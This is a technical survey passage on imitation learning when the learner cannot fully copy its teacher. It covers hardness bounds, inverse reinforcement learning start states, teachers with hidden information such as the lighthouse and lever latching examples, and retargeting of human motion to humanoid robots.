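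Rohatgi and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, which compute next-token probabilities by applying a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features, roughly like a language model in which only the last layer is trained. Ordinary training learns these models efficiently when the target is representable. When it is not, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of $H$, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

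The assumption concerns a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For many random strings, they report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd, but some of the reports are wrong. Cryptographers assume no fast algorithm can tell the reports from random bits. The proof spreads such a puzzle across the tokens of a sequence, so each token on its own looks nearly random.

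The theorem does not rule out a moderate improvement, such as a factor of $\sqrt H$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns $K$ tokens at a time and reduces the factor to about $H/K$. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed $K$, but its running time rises steeply as $K$ grows.

### What worst-case results imply for language models

These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that real training runs into them. The lower bound for token-by-token methods is especially remote from practice. Its smallest possible squared distance is $2^{-H}$, or about $10^{-30}$ for 100 tokens, and a hundred times that is still far too small to notice. The bound also concerns policies that share no parameters between positions. The two-policy example is more worrying, because training can pick a policy that is wrong 13.9% of the time when one that is wrong 0.1%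 of the time is available. The hardness result does not apply to a student that has access to its teacher's probabilities, so it has little bearing on most distillation.

The theory is also difficult to apply to pretraining. Suppose a model differs from human writers by a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.01 at each token. Over 1,000 tokens, the squared distance between whole texts is about 1.99 out of a possible 2. If even the best policy is that far from the target, the guarantees are all empty, whether they multiply its distance by a constant or by $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for language-model pretraining. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* points out that models trained on next-token prediction work well in practice despite the misspecification.

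The theory shows that training may give up some accuracy on common prompts to avoid a long run of penalties on a rare prompt that the model cannot handle. It does not predict that long answers from language models must go wrong. How often this tradeoff occurs in large models is an empirical question that the proofs do not address.

### Learning which mistakes are costly

A learner that cannot copy its teacher in every situation will make some mistakes, and recordings of the teacher do not show which ones are serious. Footage of a driver who keeps to the lane does not show that one edge of the road borders grass and the other a cliff. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the learner therefore has to practise in the environment.

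The same error rate does more damage in longer episodes, especially if the learner cannot recover. Suppose an episode has 100 steps worth one point each, and the learner errs once in 1,000 steps. If it recovers immediately, it loses about 0.1 points per episode. If an error ruins the rest of the episode, and the learner cannot stop or hand over control, it loses about 5 points. Doubling the episode length doubles the first loss but nearly quadruples the second, which is why researchers say these errors compound quadratically.

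The ρ-estimator uses recordings alone, but it doesn't remove the need for practice. It only guarantees a policy nearly as close to the teacher as the closest one in the class, which helps little when no policy in the class is close.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between two steps. The first picks, from an assumed set, the reward function under which the expert most outperforms the learner. The second improves the learner under that reward by trial and error. Searching from the beginning of every episode can take an exponential number of attempts, so earlier work reduced the search by starting the learner's practice in states from the expert's recordings. This makes sense if the learner can match the expert exactly, but otherwise it can fail in two ways.

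The learner may be unable to reach the expert's state. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not get to the halfway point, so practising the second half is wasted effort. Or the learner may reach the state but be unable to do what the expert does next. A robot arm can bring a peg close to a hole, as a person does, but may be unable to insert the peg without a sense of touch.

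### What is possible, and at what cost

If computation were free, the learner could do well without practice from any particular state. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method called STILE, which assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to every action. It compares the states and actions that each policy would visit with those in the expert's recordings, using the tests that best tell pairs of policies apart. With high probability the policy it returns satisfies

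$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_E}\rVert_1+\text{a term that vanishes with more data}.$$

Here $J$ is the total reward, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy, and $d^\pi$ the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the episode. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the best policy's visits differ from the expert's by 0.01 in total, the loss from misspecification is at most 3 points out of a possible 100. The loss grows in proportion to the episode's length, not its square. But comparing every pair among a thousand policies takes about half a million comparisons, and a neural network can represent far too many policies to compare this way.

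Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, for episodes of 30 steps, there is a class of about a billion policies for which any algorithm needs on the order of a billion queries to come within 1/4 of the best return. The queries may go to a simulator or to an expert who reports the exact value of each action. An efficient method therefore has to assume something about the policy class, the rewards or the environment.

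The assumption is reward-agnostic policy completeness. For each policy in the class and each reward function in the assumed set, we compare two gains on the states that the expert visits. The first is how much the policy could gain by switching to the best action in each state, whether or not the learner can represent such a rule. The second is how much it could gain by switching to another policy in the class. The completeness error $\epsilon_\Pi$ is the largest difference between the two gains over all policies and rewards. It can be small even if the learner never copies the expert's actions, as long as the learner always has something nearly as good to do.

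With unlimited expert data, their algorithm, GUITAR, satisfies

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\;\le\;H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{m}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average of the learned policies, $\epsilon$ the accuracy of the trial-and-error search, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions and $m$ the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first, which is the price of misspecification. At $H=100$ and $\epsilon_\Pi=0.02$, that price is at most 2 points. At $\epsilon_\Pi=1$ it would be the whole 100 points, so the bound is useful only when the completeness error is well below 1. It also doesn't measure whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. On a task like walking along a cliff, where nobody recovers from a fall, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition misses the main difficulty.

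### Where practice should start

It makes sense for the learner to practise in states that a good representable policy would visit, because it can reach those states and continue from them as that policy does. Nobody knows that policy in advance, since training is meant to find it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest approximating its states with other data, such as mediocre demonstrations by a robot with the same body or recordings of robots playing freely.

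Their theory supports this only in part. The bound depends on the quality of the extra data through a coverage factor, the largest ratio between how often the good policy visits a state and how often the data contains it. This factor is at least 1 and multiplies the misspecification term, so the bound improves only when coverage is good and expert recordings are scarce. With unlimited expert recordings, the bound gives no reason to add other data. Most of the experiments had plenty of expert data, so they are better evidence than the theory.

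All the interactive methods in these experiments used the same algorithm and differed only in where practice began. One method started at the beginning of the episode, FILTER started from the expert's states, and GUITAR started from states that the best representable policy visits.

In the first test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a small maze. The expert took the upper corridor for a reward of 1. That corridor was blocked in the learner's maze, so the learner had to take the lower one, for a reward of at most 0.9. The two routes shared only the start and the goal. The researchers recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from the expert and 100,000 from a policy trained in the learner's maze. Over 10 random seeds, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the task. In a milder version, episodes ended after 50 steps, before the learner could reach the second half of the expert's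 route. GUITAR again learned faster than FILTER, though by a smaller margin.

Another test changed the learner's body. The simulated humanoid had a 50% thicker right thigh, a 33% larger right foot, and a left knee that bent over a different range. The four-legged robot had 38% larger leg segments. FILTER could not run because the simulator cannot put one body into a pose recorded from another. GUITAR learned faster than the method that started from the beginning, and behaviour cloning did poorly throughout.

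These results show that the starting states matter a great deal, but in the main experiments those states came from a policy that was already the best the learner could have. A real project would not have such a policy before training. A separate experiment used rougher data, from experts that took random actions 5% or 25% of the time. There was no benefit on the humanoid, where the policy cloned from that data was poor. However, the learner in that experiment had the same body as the expert, so the result does not directly test misspecification.

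Broad coverage is not always necessary either. On a larger maze, practising from only the expert's short trajectories (under 500 steps) worked as well as practising from all of them, but practising from only the long ones failed. The short trajectories were concentrated closer to the goals.

### Assuming structure in the values

A learner without access to the environment can still avoid assuming a representable expert if it assumes something about rewards. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* takes this approach with an algorithm called SPOIL. It works with action values. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. A standard identity gives the difference in performance between expert and learner, up to a constant, as

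$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\big[\,Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,\pi)\,\big],$$

where the second term is the average value of the learner's own action in the same state. The states and actions in this formula come from the expert's recordings, so the learner doesn't have to visit new states to compute it. What it lacks is $Q^\pi$, because it never sees a reward.

SPOIL assumes a set of functions that contains the true values of every policy. In each round, a critic picks the function that scores the expert's recorded actions furthest above the learner's. The learner then shifts probability toward the actions that this function scores highly. If even the largest gap the critic can find becomes small, the gap under the true values is small too.

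When the values are weighted sums of $d$ known features, SPOIL needs a number of expert samples proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic terms, to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. This number does not depend on how complex the expert is. For more general value functions, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

This is consistent with the hardness results of Rohatgi and colleagues, because it only has to do well under rewards whose values lie in the assumed set, rather than stay close to the expert under every possible reward. The assumption is strong, since it must hold for every policy and the features must capture everything about the situation that affects reward. The car without side cameras violates it. No policy available to that car can match its driver, so no algorithm could make the guarantee true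 there.

The main experiment used a random problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. One expert was a simple linear policy, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate it. SPOIL did well with both, while behaviour cloning did much worse when learning from the neural network. This tests the claim that the expert's complexity does not matter. It does not test misspecification, because the behaviour-cloning class contained the expert in both cases. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, SPOIL outperformed behaviour cloning and roughly matched IQ-Learn, a leading method of a similar kind. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* predicts that behaviour cloning will do better when the policy is simple and the environment complex, a situation it describes as not unusual.

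## What happens when the teacher sees more than the learner?

Learning by copying a perfect teacher can be worse than learning by trial and error. Scheffer, Greiner and Darken (1997), in *Why Experimentation can be better than 'Perfect Guidance'*, compared a learner that copies a perfect operator of a machine with one that guesses a control policy, tries it out, and changes it if it performs badly. The second learner can often learn more effectively, especially when different situations look the same to it, a problem that *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* calls perceptual aliasing. Trial and error scores a policy by what happens when the learner uses it, rather than, as copying does, by how closely it matches an operator who can tell the situations apart.

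Engineers often give the teacher extra information because that makes a good teacher easy to build. A program with a map can compute the shortest path to a goal, and a simulator can supply the exact speed of each of a robot's joints, while the learner has only a camera.

### The learner copies an average

Suppose the learner receives an observation $o$ that several full situations $s$ could have produced, and let $\mu(s\mid o)$ be the share of each among the training cases that look like $o$. The learner's average cross-entropy on those cases is

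$$-\sum_s \mu(s\mid o)\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid o) \;=\; -\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid o),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s\mu(s\mid o)\,\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

The two sides are equal because the learner must use the same probabilities in all of these situations, so the logarithm of those probabilities does not depend on $s$. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between $\bar\pi$ and $\pi$, which is lowest when the two are equal. Weihs and colleagues use this argument to prove that the best imitator takes each action with the teacher's probability of that action, averaged over everything the imitator cannot see. They assume that the learner's policy class contains every policy that depends only on the observation, so the result holds even for a learner with unlimited capacity.

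Some loss remains at this optimum. Write $A$ for the teacher's action, $S$ for the full situation and $O$ for the observation. The remaining cross-entropy is the uncertainty about the action given the observation, and it splits into two parts:

$$H(A\mid O)=H(A\mid S)+I(A;S\mid O).$$

The learner's uncertainty about the teacher's action has two sources. The first is the teacher's own randomness. The second is the mutual information between the action and the hidden part of the situation, given what the learner sees. This mutual information measures how much knowing the hidden part would improve predictions of the action. It equals the lowest average forward KL from the teacher that any learner with the same observations can achieve.

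If two hidden states are equally likely and the teacher takes opposite actions in them, the floor is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 per decision. If one of the states occurs 90% of the time, the floor drops to 0.325. If the teacher acts the same way in both states, the floor is zero, no matter how much is hidden from the learner.

The floor limits how well the learner can imitate, but it is a poor guide to how well the learner can perform. To the car without side cameras, the driver's choice looks like a coin flip, so the floor is $\ln 2$. Imitating the driver does no harm in this case, because every policy available to the car scores 0.5. In other problems, the learner could do much better by not imitating the teacher.

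### Doors and a lighthouse

One of these is the problem with the locked door and the randomly placed prize, which Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors. Adding doors makes imitation worse, because all but one of the doors without a code are bad. With $N$ doors, the imitator's expected return is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which falls from about −0.67 with four doors to about −1.56 with ten. Entering the correct code still earns 1. Typing random digits earns about 0, which is better than imitation when there are four or more doors.

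Weihs and colleagues trained agents on a version with four doors and a ten-digit code made of 0s, 1s and 2s. After about 300,000 steps, imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning 0, and standard combinations of the two −0.17. These scores are for the best of ten randomly chosen training settings, which may be why imitation scored slightly above its theoretical value. Reinforcement learning avoided the bad doors but did not find the code, which is unsurprising, since there are 59,049 possible codes and 300,000 steps allow at most about 30,000 attempts. Starting with imitation makes the search harder, because the agent first has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors. Only the methods based on their own algorithm, ADVISOR, scored 1. ADVISOR imitates mainly where the student can reproduce the teacher's choice.

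In their second example, the lighthouse, the learner fails to search. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is at one end, chosen at random. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only $i$ squares in each direction, though it remembers everything it has seen and done.

Until the learner sees an end, it cannot tell whether the teacher would go left or right. Averaging the two makes it step left or right at random, and a random walk takes $(N-i)^2$ steps on average to get within sight of an end. Half the time the goal is at that end, $i$ steps away. Otherwise it is at the other end, $2N-i$ steps away, so the remaining distance averages $N$ steps. A sensible searcher would pick a direction and keep going until it saw an end, which takes only $N-i$ steps. With a sight radius of 1, the expected totals are as follows.

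| Policy | $N=10$ | $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 91 steps | 9,901 steps |
| Sensible searcher | 19 steps | 199 steps |
| Teacher | 10 steps | 100 steps |

Of the first two policies, the worse one has the lower training loss. While neither end is in sight, the imitator's loss is 0.69 per step. A searcher that goes right 99% of the time finishes in about 19 steps, but its loss is 2.31 per step because the teacher would have gone left half the time.

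The teacher never demonstrates looking for the goal, because it already knows where the goal is. None of its recordings show an agent walking to one end, finding nothing and turning back. Asking the teacher for advice during the learner's own attempts, as DAgger does, would not help. The teacher would advise going left or right according to where the goal was, and the learner would average the answers and again choose at random. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hide some of the task's information from the human demonstrator, so that the demonstrations include the search. Extra information can make a teacher perform better but also make it harder for the learner to follow, and *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analyses this tradeoff.

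Weihs and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional lighthouse task, varying how far the teacher and student could see. They trained each pairing 25 times by behaviour cloning. Students did nearly as well as their range of vision allowed when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. However, the widest gaps did not always produce the worst students.

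Results from simulated homes fit this pattern. When the agent had to reach given coordinates, imitation alone succeeded 76.7% of the time and reinforcement learning 79.0%. When it had to find an object of a given type, which requires searching, the success rates were 13.6% and 31.6%. The two tasks also used different simulators and amounts of training, so the need to search may not fully explain the larger gap.

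### When the history reveals the secret

In the lighthouse, the learner eventually finds out what the teacher knew. Swamy and colleagues study problems of this kind, in which something hidden stays fixed for a whole episode and the learner's history gradually reveals it. They prove that a learner can match the teacher's average reward over a long episode if it can eventually identify the hidden fact from its history and can recover from its early mistakes. Poisoned Doors fails the second condition because the learner finds out which door was good only after opening one.

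The learner must also train on its own behaviour, either by querying the teacher, as in DAgger, or by practising in the environment. A learner trained only on the teacher's recordings can misread its own history. Swamy and colleagues show this with a five-lever version of the lever problem. The feedback on whether each pull was right is sometimes false, and the teacher occasionally pulls a wrong lever.

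Let $c$ be the correct lever, $a_i$ the lever pulled at step $i$ and $y_i$ the signal. A learner trained on recordings treats its past pulls as though the teacher had made them, so its belief about $c$ is

$$p_{\text{recordings}}(c)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi^*(a_i\mid c)\,P(y_i\mid a_i,c).$$

In the recordings this is correct, because the teacher's pulls do reveal which lever is right. The learner's own first pull is a guess and reveals nothing. A learner trained on its own behaviour therefore leaves out the first factor and uses only the signals:

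$$p_{\text{own behaviour}}(c)\;\propto\;\prod_i P(y_i\mid a_i,c).$$

Suppose the teacher errs 10% of the time and the signal is false 20% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and receives the signal "wrong". The second formula lowers the probability that this lever is correct from 20% to about 6%. The first raises it to 69%, because a teacher would rarely have pulled the lever unless it was correct. A learner using the first formula therefore pulls it again, treats that pull as further evidence, and may continue indefinitely. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In their experiments, a latched learner was right in only one episode in five after 2,000 pulls, the same as chance.

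Whether a learner latches depends sharply on how often the teacher errs and how often the signals are false. If the teacher errs 10% of the time, the signals eventually overcome a wrong belief only if fewer than about 3% of them are false. If the teacher errs half the time, the limit rises to 20%. A teacher that errs more often is safer to copy here because its pulls are weaker evidence of which lever is correct. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a small change in either error rate could determine whether the learner matched its teacher. Learners trained on their own behaviour matched the teacher whenever the signals carried any information.

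Engineers have seen latching in self-driving systems, where a learner with access to its past actions repeats its last steering, braking or acceleration. Learners missing information are usually given more history, but that history also contains their past actions. On several simulated control tasks, learners trained on recordings did worse with history, while learners trained on their own behaviour used it to work out what was hidden. The mistake also makes a learner overconfident. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes agents that take unsafe actions while expecting every action to be safe, because the teacher they copied knew which actions were safe.

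The lighthouse result assumed that training covered all situations equally, including ones the teacher would never get into. If the learner trained only on recordings of the teacher's walks, its first step would be random. It would then treat that step as evidence of where the goal lay and keep going the same way. It would reach one end quickly, but half the time the goal would not be there, and the recordings would not show what to do next.

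Training the learner on its own behaviour corrects its beliefs but doesn't teach it to search efficiently. In the lever problem, the learner ends up pulling each lever with a probability roughly equal to its belief that the lever is correct, a strategy called Thompson sampling. This works well because every pull yields some information. The lighthouse learner follows the same rule, but its steps reveal nothing until it nears an end, so the rule produces a random walk.

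### When the learner can almost see

Many robots do not need to search, because their cameras show nearly everything that matters. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) asked in *To Distill or Decide?* when such a robot should copy a teacher that has the full state rather than use reinforcement learning on the images alone.

Their main quantity is the decodability error. Let $b_h(s)$ be the probability that the hidden state at step $h$ is $s$, given everything the learner has observed and done so far. The decodability error is

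$$\varepsilon_h=\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\max_s b_h(s)\,\big],$$

the average chance that the learner's best guess of the state is wrong. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a learner that averages the teacher's actions over these beliefs loses at most $2\sum_h\varepsilon_h$ compared with the teacher. With an error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, that is at most 0.2. In the lighthouse the error starts at 0.5, so the bound reaches 1 at the first step and guarantees nothing.

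How the error changes over time depends on how predictable the world is. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that misidentifies the state with a small probability $\delta$. If the world changes predictably, each reading helps to correct earlier ones, and the error shrinks exponentially. The total loss is then of order $\delta$, however long the episode is. If the world changes randomly, old readings may be useless for identifying the current state. In the worst case, the probability that the learner departs from the teacher at some point in the episode is of order $\delta H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With $\delta$ at 1% and 100 steps, a departure is likely. Reinforcement learning is easier in that worst case, because each step becomes a separate problem of finding the best action for the current reading.

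The experiments used three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid) that had to walk or run using images. The teacher had the full state, and the learner usually had the last three images. With no added randomness, distillation by DAgger did best on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the other two.

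Song and colleagues then added random noise to the humanoid's and the dog's movements. Reinforcement learning improved relative to distillation as the noise increased, and did better than distillation at the higher noise levels. Giving the humanoid's learner more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help distillation. These results agree with the theory, although the noise was artificial and the theory covers a much simpler kind of problem.

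The images did not fully reveal the state, even without noise. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the state from images. The networks predicted the left elbow's angle almost perfectly, but their error for the left ankle's turning speed was 0.82, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1. Errors were largest at the start of an episode. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error may come from imperfect training.

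They also varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps. The share of reward lost rose strongly with length for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the teacher's policy. The comparison spans two separate studies, but it suggests that misspecification causes more of the growth in errors over long episodes than a shortage of recordings does.

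### A noisier teacher can be better to copy

The lowest imitation loss the learner can reach depends on how much the teacher's actions reveal about the hidden state, so a teacher that acts similarly in situations the learner confuses is easier to copy, even if the learner sees no more than before. Song and colleagues measure this with the action-prediction error, which replaces the chance of misjudging the state with the chance of misjudging the teacher's action.

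The researchers trained teachers with extra noise in their movements to make them act more alike across similar states. A robot stepping onto a ledge illustrates their explanation. Without noise, every foothold on the ledge is equally good, so the teacher may choose one near the left edge in one state and one near the right edge in a nearly identical state. If noise can make its foot slip a little, it does better to aim for the middle in both. But with too much noise, no foothold is safe, and the teacher's choices may start to vary again.

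The researchers trained teachers at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each into a student that acted at a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained at higher noise levels were easier to predict and produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the student's environment had no noise.

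Song and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, but it shows that a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well its students will perform. Other methods train the teacher so that the student can imitate it.

### How often can a student agree with its teacher?

*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding et al., 2026) estimates the highest agreement with a teacher that any student could reach. The student chooses which piece of information to get next, such as the result of a medical test. During training, the teacher looks up the result of every test the patient has not yet had, feeds each one to a diagnostic model, and ranks the tests by how close the model then comes to the true diagnosis. The student sees only the results so far.

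If $a^*$ is the teacher's top choice, a student does best to pick whichever choice is most common among cases that look the same to it. The highest possible agreement is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a P(a^*=a\mid o)\Big].$$

In the lighthouse example, this is 0.5 until an end comes into view. The random walker and the sensible searcher both reach 0.5, so we can't use agreement to tell a bad substitute from a good one.

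To estimate the probabilities, Meng and colleagues used the visible information to find each case's nearest neighbours, then counted how often the teacher's most common choice appeared among them. The table shows the results at the start, when only the free information is available.

| Dataset | Choices | Estimated highest agreement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (synthetic) | 11 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
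| Adult (census) | 12 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 11 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| PhysioNet (intensive care) | 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 6 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

These are rough estimates rather than strict limits. Picking the most common choice in a small group inflates the result. With ten neighbours, the number that Meng and colleagues use in a related check, and eleven equally likely choices, chance alone would give about 0.27, not 0.09. The figure for Cube is barely above 0.27. But neighbours are only similar, so a group can mix cases that the student could tell apart, which lowers the estimate.

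Meng and colleagues conclude that students fall short of the teacher mainly because they lack information. Changing the student's architecture moved accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, which supports this. Training students on the test cases themselves closed between 16% and 54% of the gap to the teacher, but this result is harder to interpret because these students can memorise answers that can't be worked out from the information they see.

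On the brain-tumour data, the student often chose different tests from its teacher, but this did little harm. The student achieved 90% of the accuracy gain available from running every test, at less than a quarter of the cost. When several tests are about equally useful, a student loses little by choosing a different one from its teacher. The teacher's knowledge of the diagnosis also made little difference. Averaged over budgets, accuracy was 0.810 for students of the full teacher, 0.800 for students of a teacher that saw the test results but not the diagnosis, and 0.767 for students of a teacher with no preference among the tests.

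## What happens when the demonstrator's body can do more?

A robot may see everything a person does and still be unable to copy it, because its legs are shorter or its motors weaker. Roboticists call turning one body's demonstration into actions for another body the correspondence problem. Often the robot can do something equivalent, such as taking two short steps in place of a long one, but some human motions have no equivalent. *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of cartwheels and of steps wider than the robot's legs are long.

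### Valuing a move the learner cannot make

Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, showed that such a mismatch can mislead even a learner that has its own reward. In their method, the learner watches an expert, the mentor, move from state to state. It doesn't see the mentor's actions, only where they lead. It knows the reward in each state, but has to discover what its own actions do. It estimates the value of a state $s$ as

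$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{\max_a\sum_t P_{\text{own}}(t\mid s,a)\,V(t),\;\; \sum_t P_{\text{mentor}}(t\mid s)\,V(t)\Big\},$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and each $P$ the estimated probability of moving to state $t$. The formula takes the better of the learner's best action and the mentor's move, so it assumes that the learner can do whatever the mentor does. When that is true, watching helps a great deal. In a maze with a 133-step solution, the learner found a reliable route in about 20,000 steps, while a learner without a mentor needed around 200,000.

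When the assumption is false, the learner overestimates some states. Suppose the mentor steps from $s$ to a state worth 10, while the learner's best action leads to a state worth 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward at $s$, the formula gives $s$ a value of 9, though the learner can obtain only 1.8. The learner keeps returning to $s$ because of this overestimate. Watching the mentor for longer does not help, because the learner's model of the mentor is already correct.

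Price and Boutilier's remedy begins with a feasibility test. Once the learner has enough experience of $s$, it compares the results of its own actions there with the result of the mentor's action. If all of its results differ significantly from the mentor's, it ignores the mentor at $s$. Until then, it assumes it can copy the mentor. This is fairly safe because the inflated value leads the learner to return to $s$ and gather the data the test needs.

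However, ignoring the mentor at $s$ can also remove useful guidance. The value of $s$ may drop sharply, and the learner may stop exploring in that direction even if two or three of its own actions would lead to the same place. The learner therefore looks for a "bridge", a sequence of up to $k$ of its own actions that rejoins the mentor's path farther on. If it doesn't know of one, it searches by random walks from $s$ and gives up after $n$ attempts.

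Price and Boutilier tried the feasibility test on a 10-by-10 grid with the start at the upper left and the goal at the lower right. The mentor could move north, south, east and west. The learner could move north, south, northeast and southwest, so to go one square east it had to move northeast and then south. Its shortest route took 27 moves, compared with the mentor's 18. Each move had a 5% chance of a random change, with $k$ = 3 and $n$ = 20. On average over ten runs, the learner with the feasibility test was the first to reach the goal at close to the best possible rate. The learner without it had some early success but often got stuck trying to copy moves it could not make, and in the long run it did worse than a learner with no mentor.

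Another grid had a river three squares wide. Each step in the river carried a penalty of 0.2, and the goal on the far side gave a reward of 1. The mentor crossed by moving east. A learner with the feasibility test but no search for bridges classified the mentor's moves as infeasible and avoided the river from then on. A learner that searched for bridges lost reward for a while, then found a crossing and quickly settled on the best route. The learner without a mentor found the goal only once in ten runs.

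Price and Boutilier chose these problems to show why their methods are needed, so the results do not show how common such failures are. They also tried a maze in which walls blocked all but two of the states on the mentor's path. The learner with the feasibility test built its own route alongside the mentor's, but did only slightly better than learning alone.

### Fitting human motion to a robot

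To train a humanoid robot, engineers often record a person's motion and convert it into a motion for the robot, a step called retargeting. They then use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a policy to follow the converted motion, called the reference.

*Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called General Motion Retargeting (GMR). An engineer first matches parts of the robot, such as the torso, hands and feet, to parts of the person. The software then lines up the two bodies in a resting pose and rescales the recorded positions, using a different factor for each body part because the proportions differ. For each frame, it starts from the previous frame's solution and searches for joint angles within the robot's limits that bring the robot's parts as close as possible to the rescaled positions and orientations. Finally, it shifts the whole motion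 up or down so that its lowest point touches the ground.

None of these steps checks whether the robot would keep its balance or whether its motors are strong enough. The feet may also slide, hover or sink into the floor. *PHUMA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds penalties to the search for joint angles when a joint exceeds 98% of its limit, when a foot that should be on the ground is above or below it, and when a foot slides during contact. On the same human motions, the share of frames in which the feet didn't sink into the floor rose from 14.9% to 96.8%, and the share without sliding rose from 55.4% to 89.7%. The corrections had little effect on fidelity, as the share of frames that closely matched the person's pose stayed at 94.8%.

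Lee and colleagues handle balance by discarding clips in which the body's centre of mass is far outside the area its feet cover. In those clips, the person was probably leaning on something the robot doesn't have, such as a chair.

### Removing motions the robot cannot track

Some motions remain impossible for the robot however carefully the software fits them. One way to find these motions automatically was proposed by He and colleagues. They retargeted about 13,000 recorded motions, which left about 10,000, and trained a policy to imitate them all in a simulator. This policy had exact positions and speeds that a real robot cannot easily measure, and it was trained without the random disturbances that prepare a policy for real hardware. If even this policy failed to follow a motion, they treated the motion as impossible and removed it, which left about 8,500.

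A policy for the real robot, trained on those 8,500 motions, succeeded on 72.5% of the full 10,000 in simulation, compared with 67.9% for the same kind of policy trained on all 10,000. The policy trained on filtered data did better even though the test included the motions the filter had removed. He and colleagues suggest that impossible motions waste training effort, but they did not test this explanation separately.

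The filter rejects a motion as impossible if one well-informed policy fails to learn it, but the motion may be representable and just hard to learn. Lee and colleagues warn that filters of this kind can reject feasible but unusual motions, and they compute their own criteria from the motion without using a policy. Two years after He and colleagues listed cartwheels as infeasible, a different humanoid from the same manufacturer did cartwheels and flips in *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026).

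A motion may also be impossible because of the surroundings. *EGM* (2025) and *SONIC* (2025) describe removing recordings of people climbing stairs or sitting on chairs, which a robot can't imitate on an empty floor. *SONIC*, an attempt to train on as much motion as possible, still filtered its data, keeping 611 hours.

### How much bad references matter

Araújo and colleagues measured the effect of retargeting by training a separate policy for each combination of 21 motions and four sets of references, using the same training method throughout. Three sets came from public retargeting methods, including GMR, and the fourth came from the robot's manufacturer. On 14 of the motions, the policies succeeded nearly every time with all four sets. Success varied on the other seven, and the table shows the worst failures from tests in a second simulator.

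| Motion | Fault in the reference | Success with this reference | Success with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long dances | Body sinks into the floor, by 60 cm in one case | 0% | 100% |
| Running with stops | Legs pass through each other | 26% | 74–100% |
| Another dance | Waist angle jumps suddenly | 51% | 100% |

The robot was capable of all these motions, since other versions of them succeeded, but the software had converted them into versions it could not perform. *Social Humanoid* (2026) reports similar results for recordings of two people interacting. Its retargeting method and a leading rival both reached 100% success on two datasets, but on a third its method scored 97%, the rival 81%, and an older method 62%.

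Araújo and colleagues trained each policy on only one motion, so their experiment can't show whether bad references interfere with learning good ones. Lee and colleagues trained policies on many motions at once, using a large collection taken mainly from internet videos. A policy trained on all 231 hours succeeded on 50.6% of held-out motions, and one trained on only the 62 hours that passed their filters succeeded on 87.0%. The held-out motions came from the filtered collection, which favours the second policy, but it also did better on 504 videos that the researchers recorded themselves, succeeding on 79.6% compared with 39.1% for the first.

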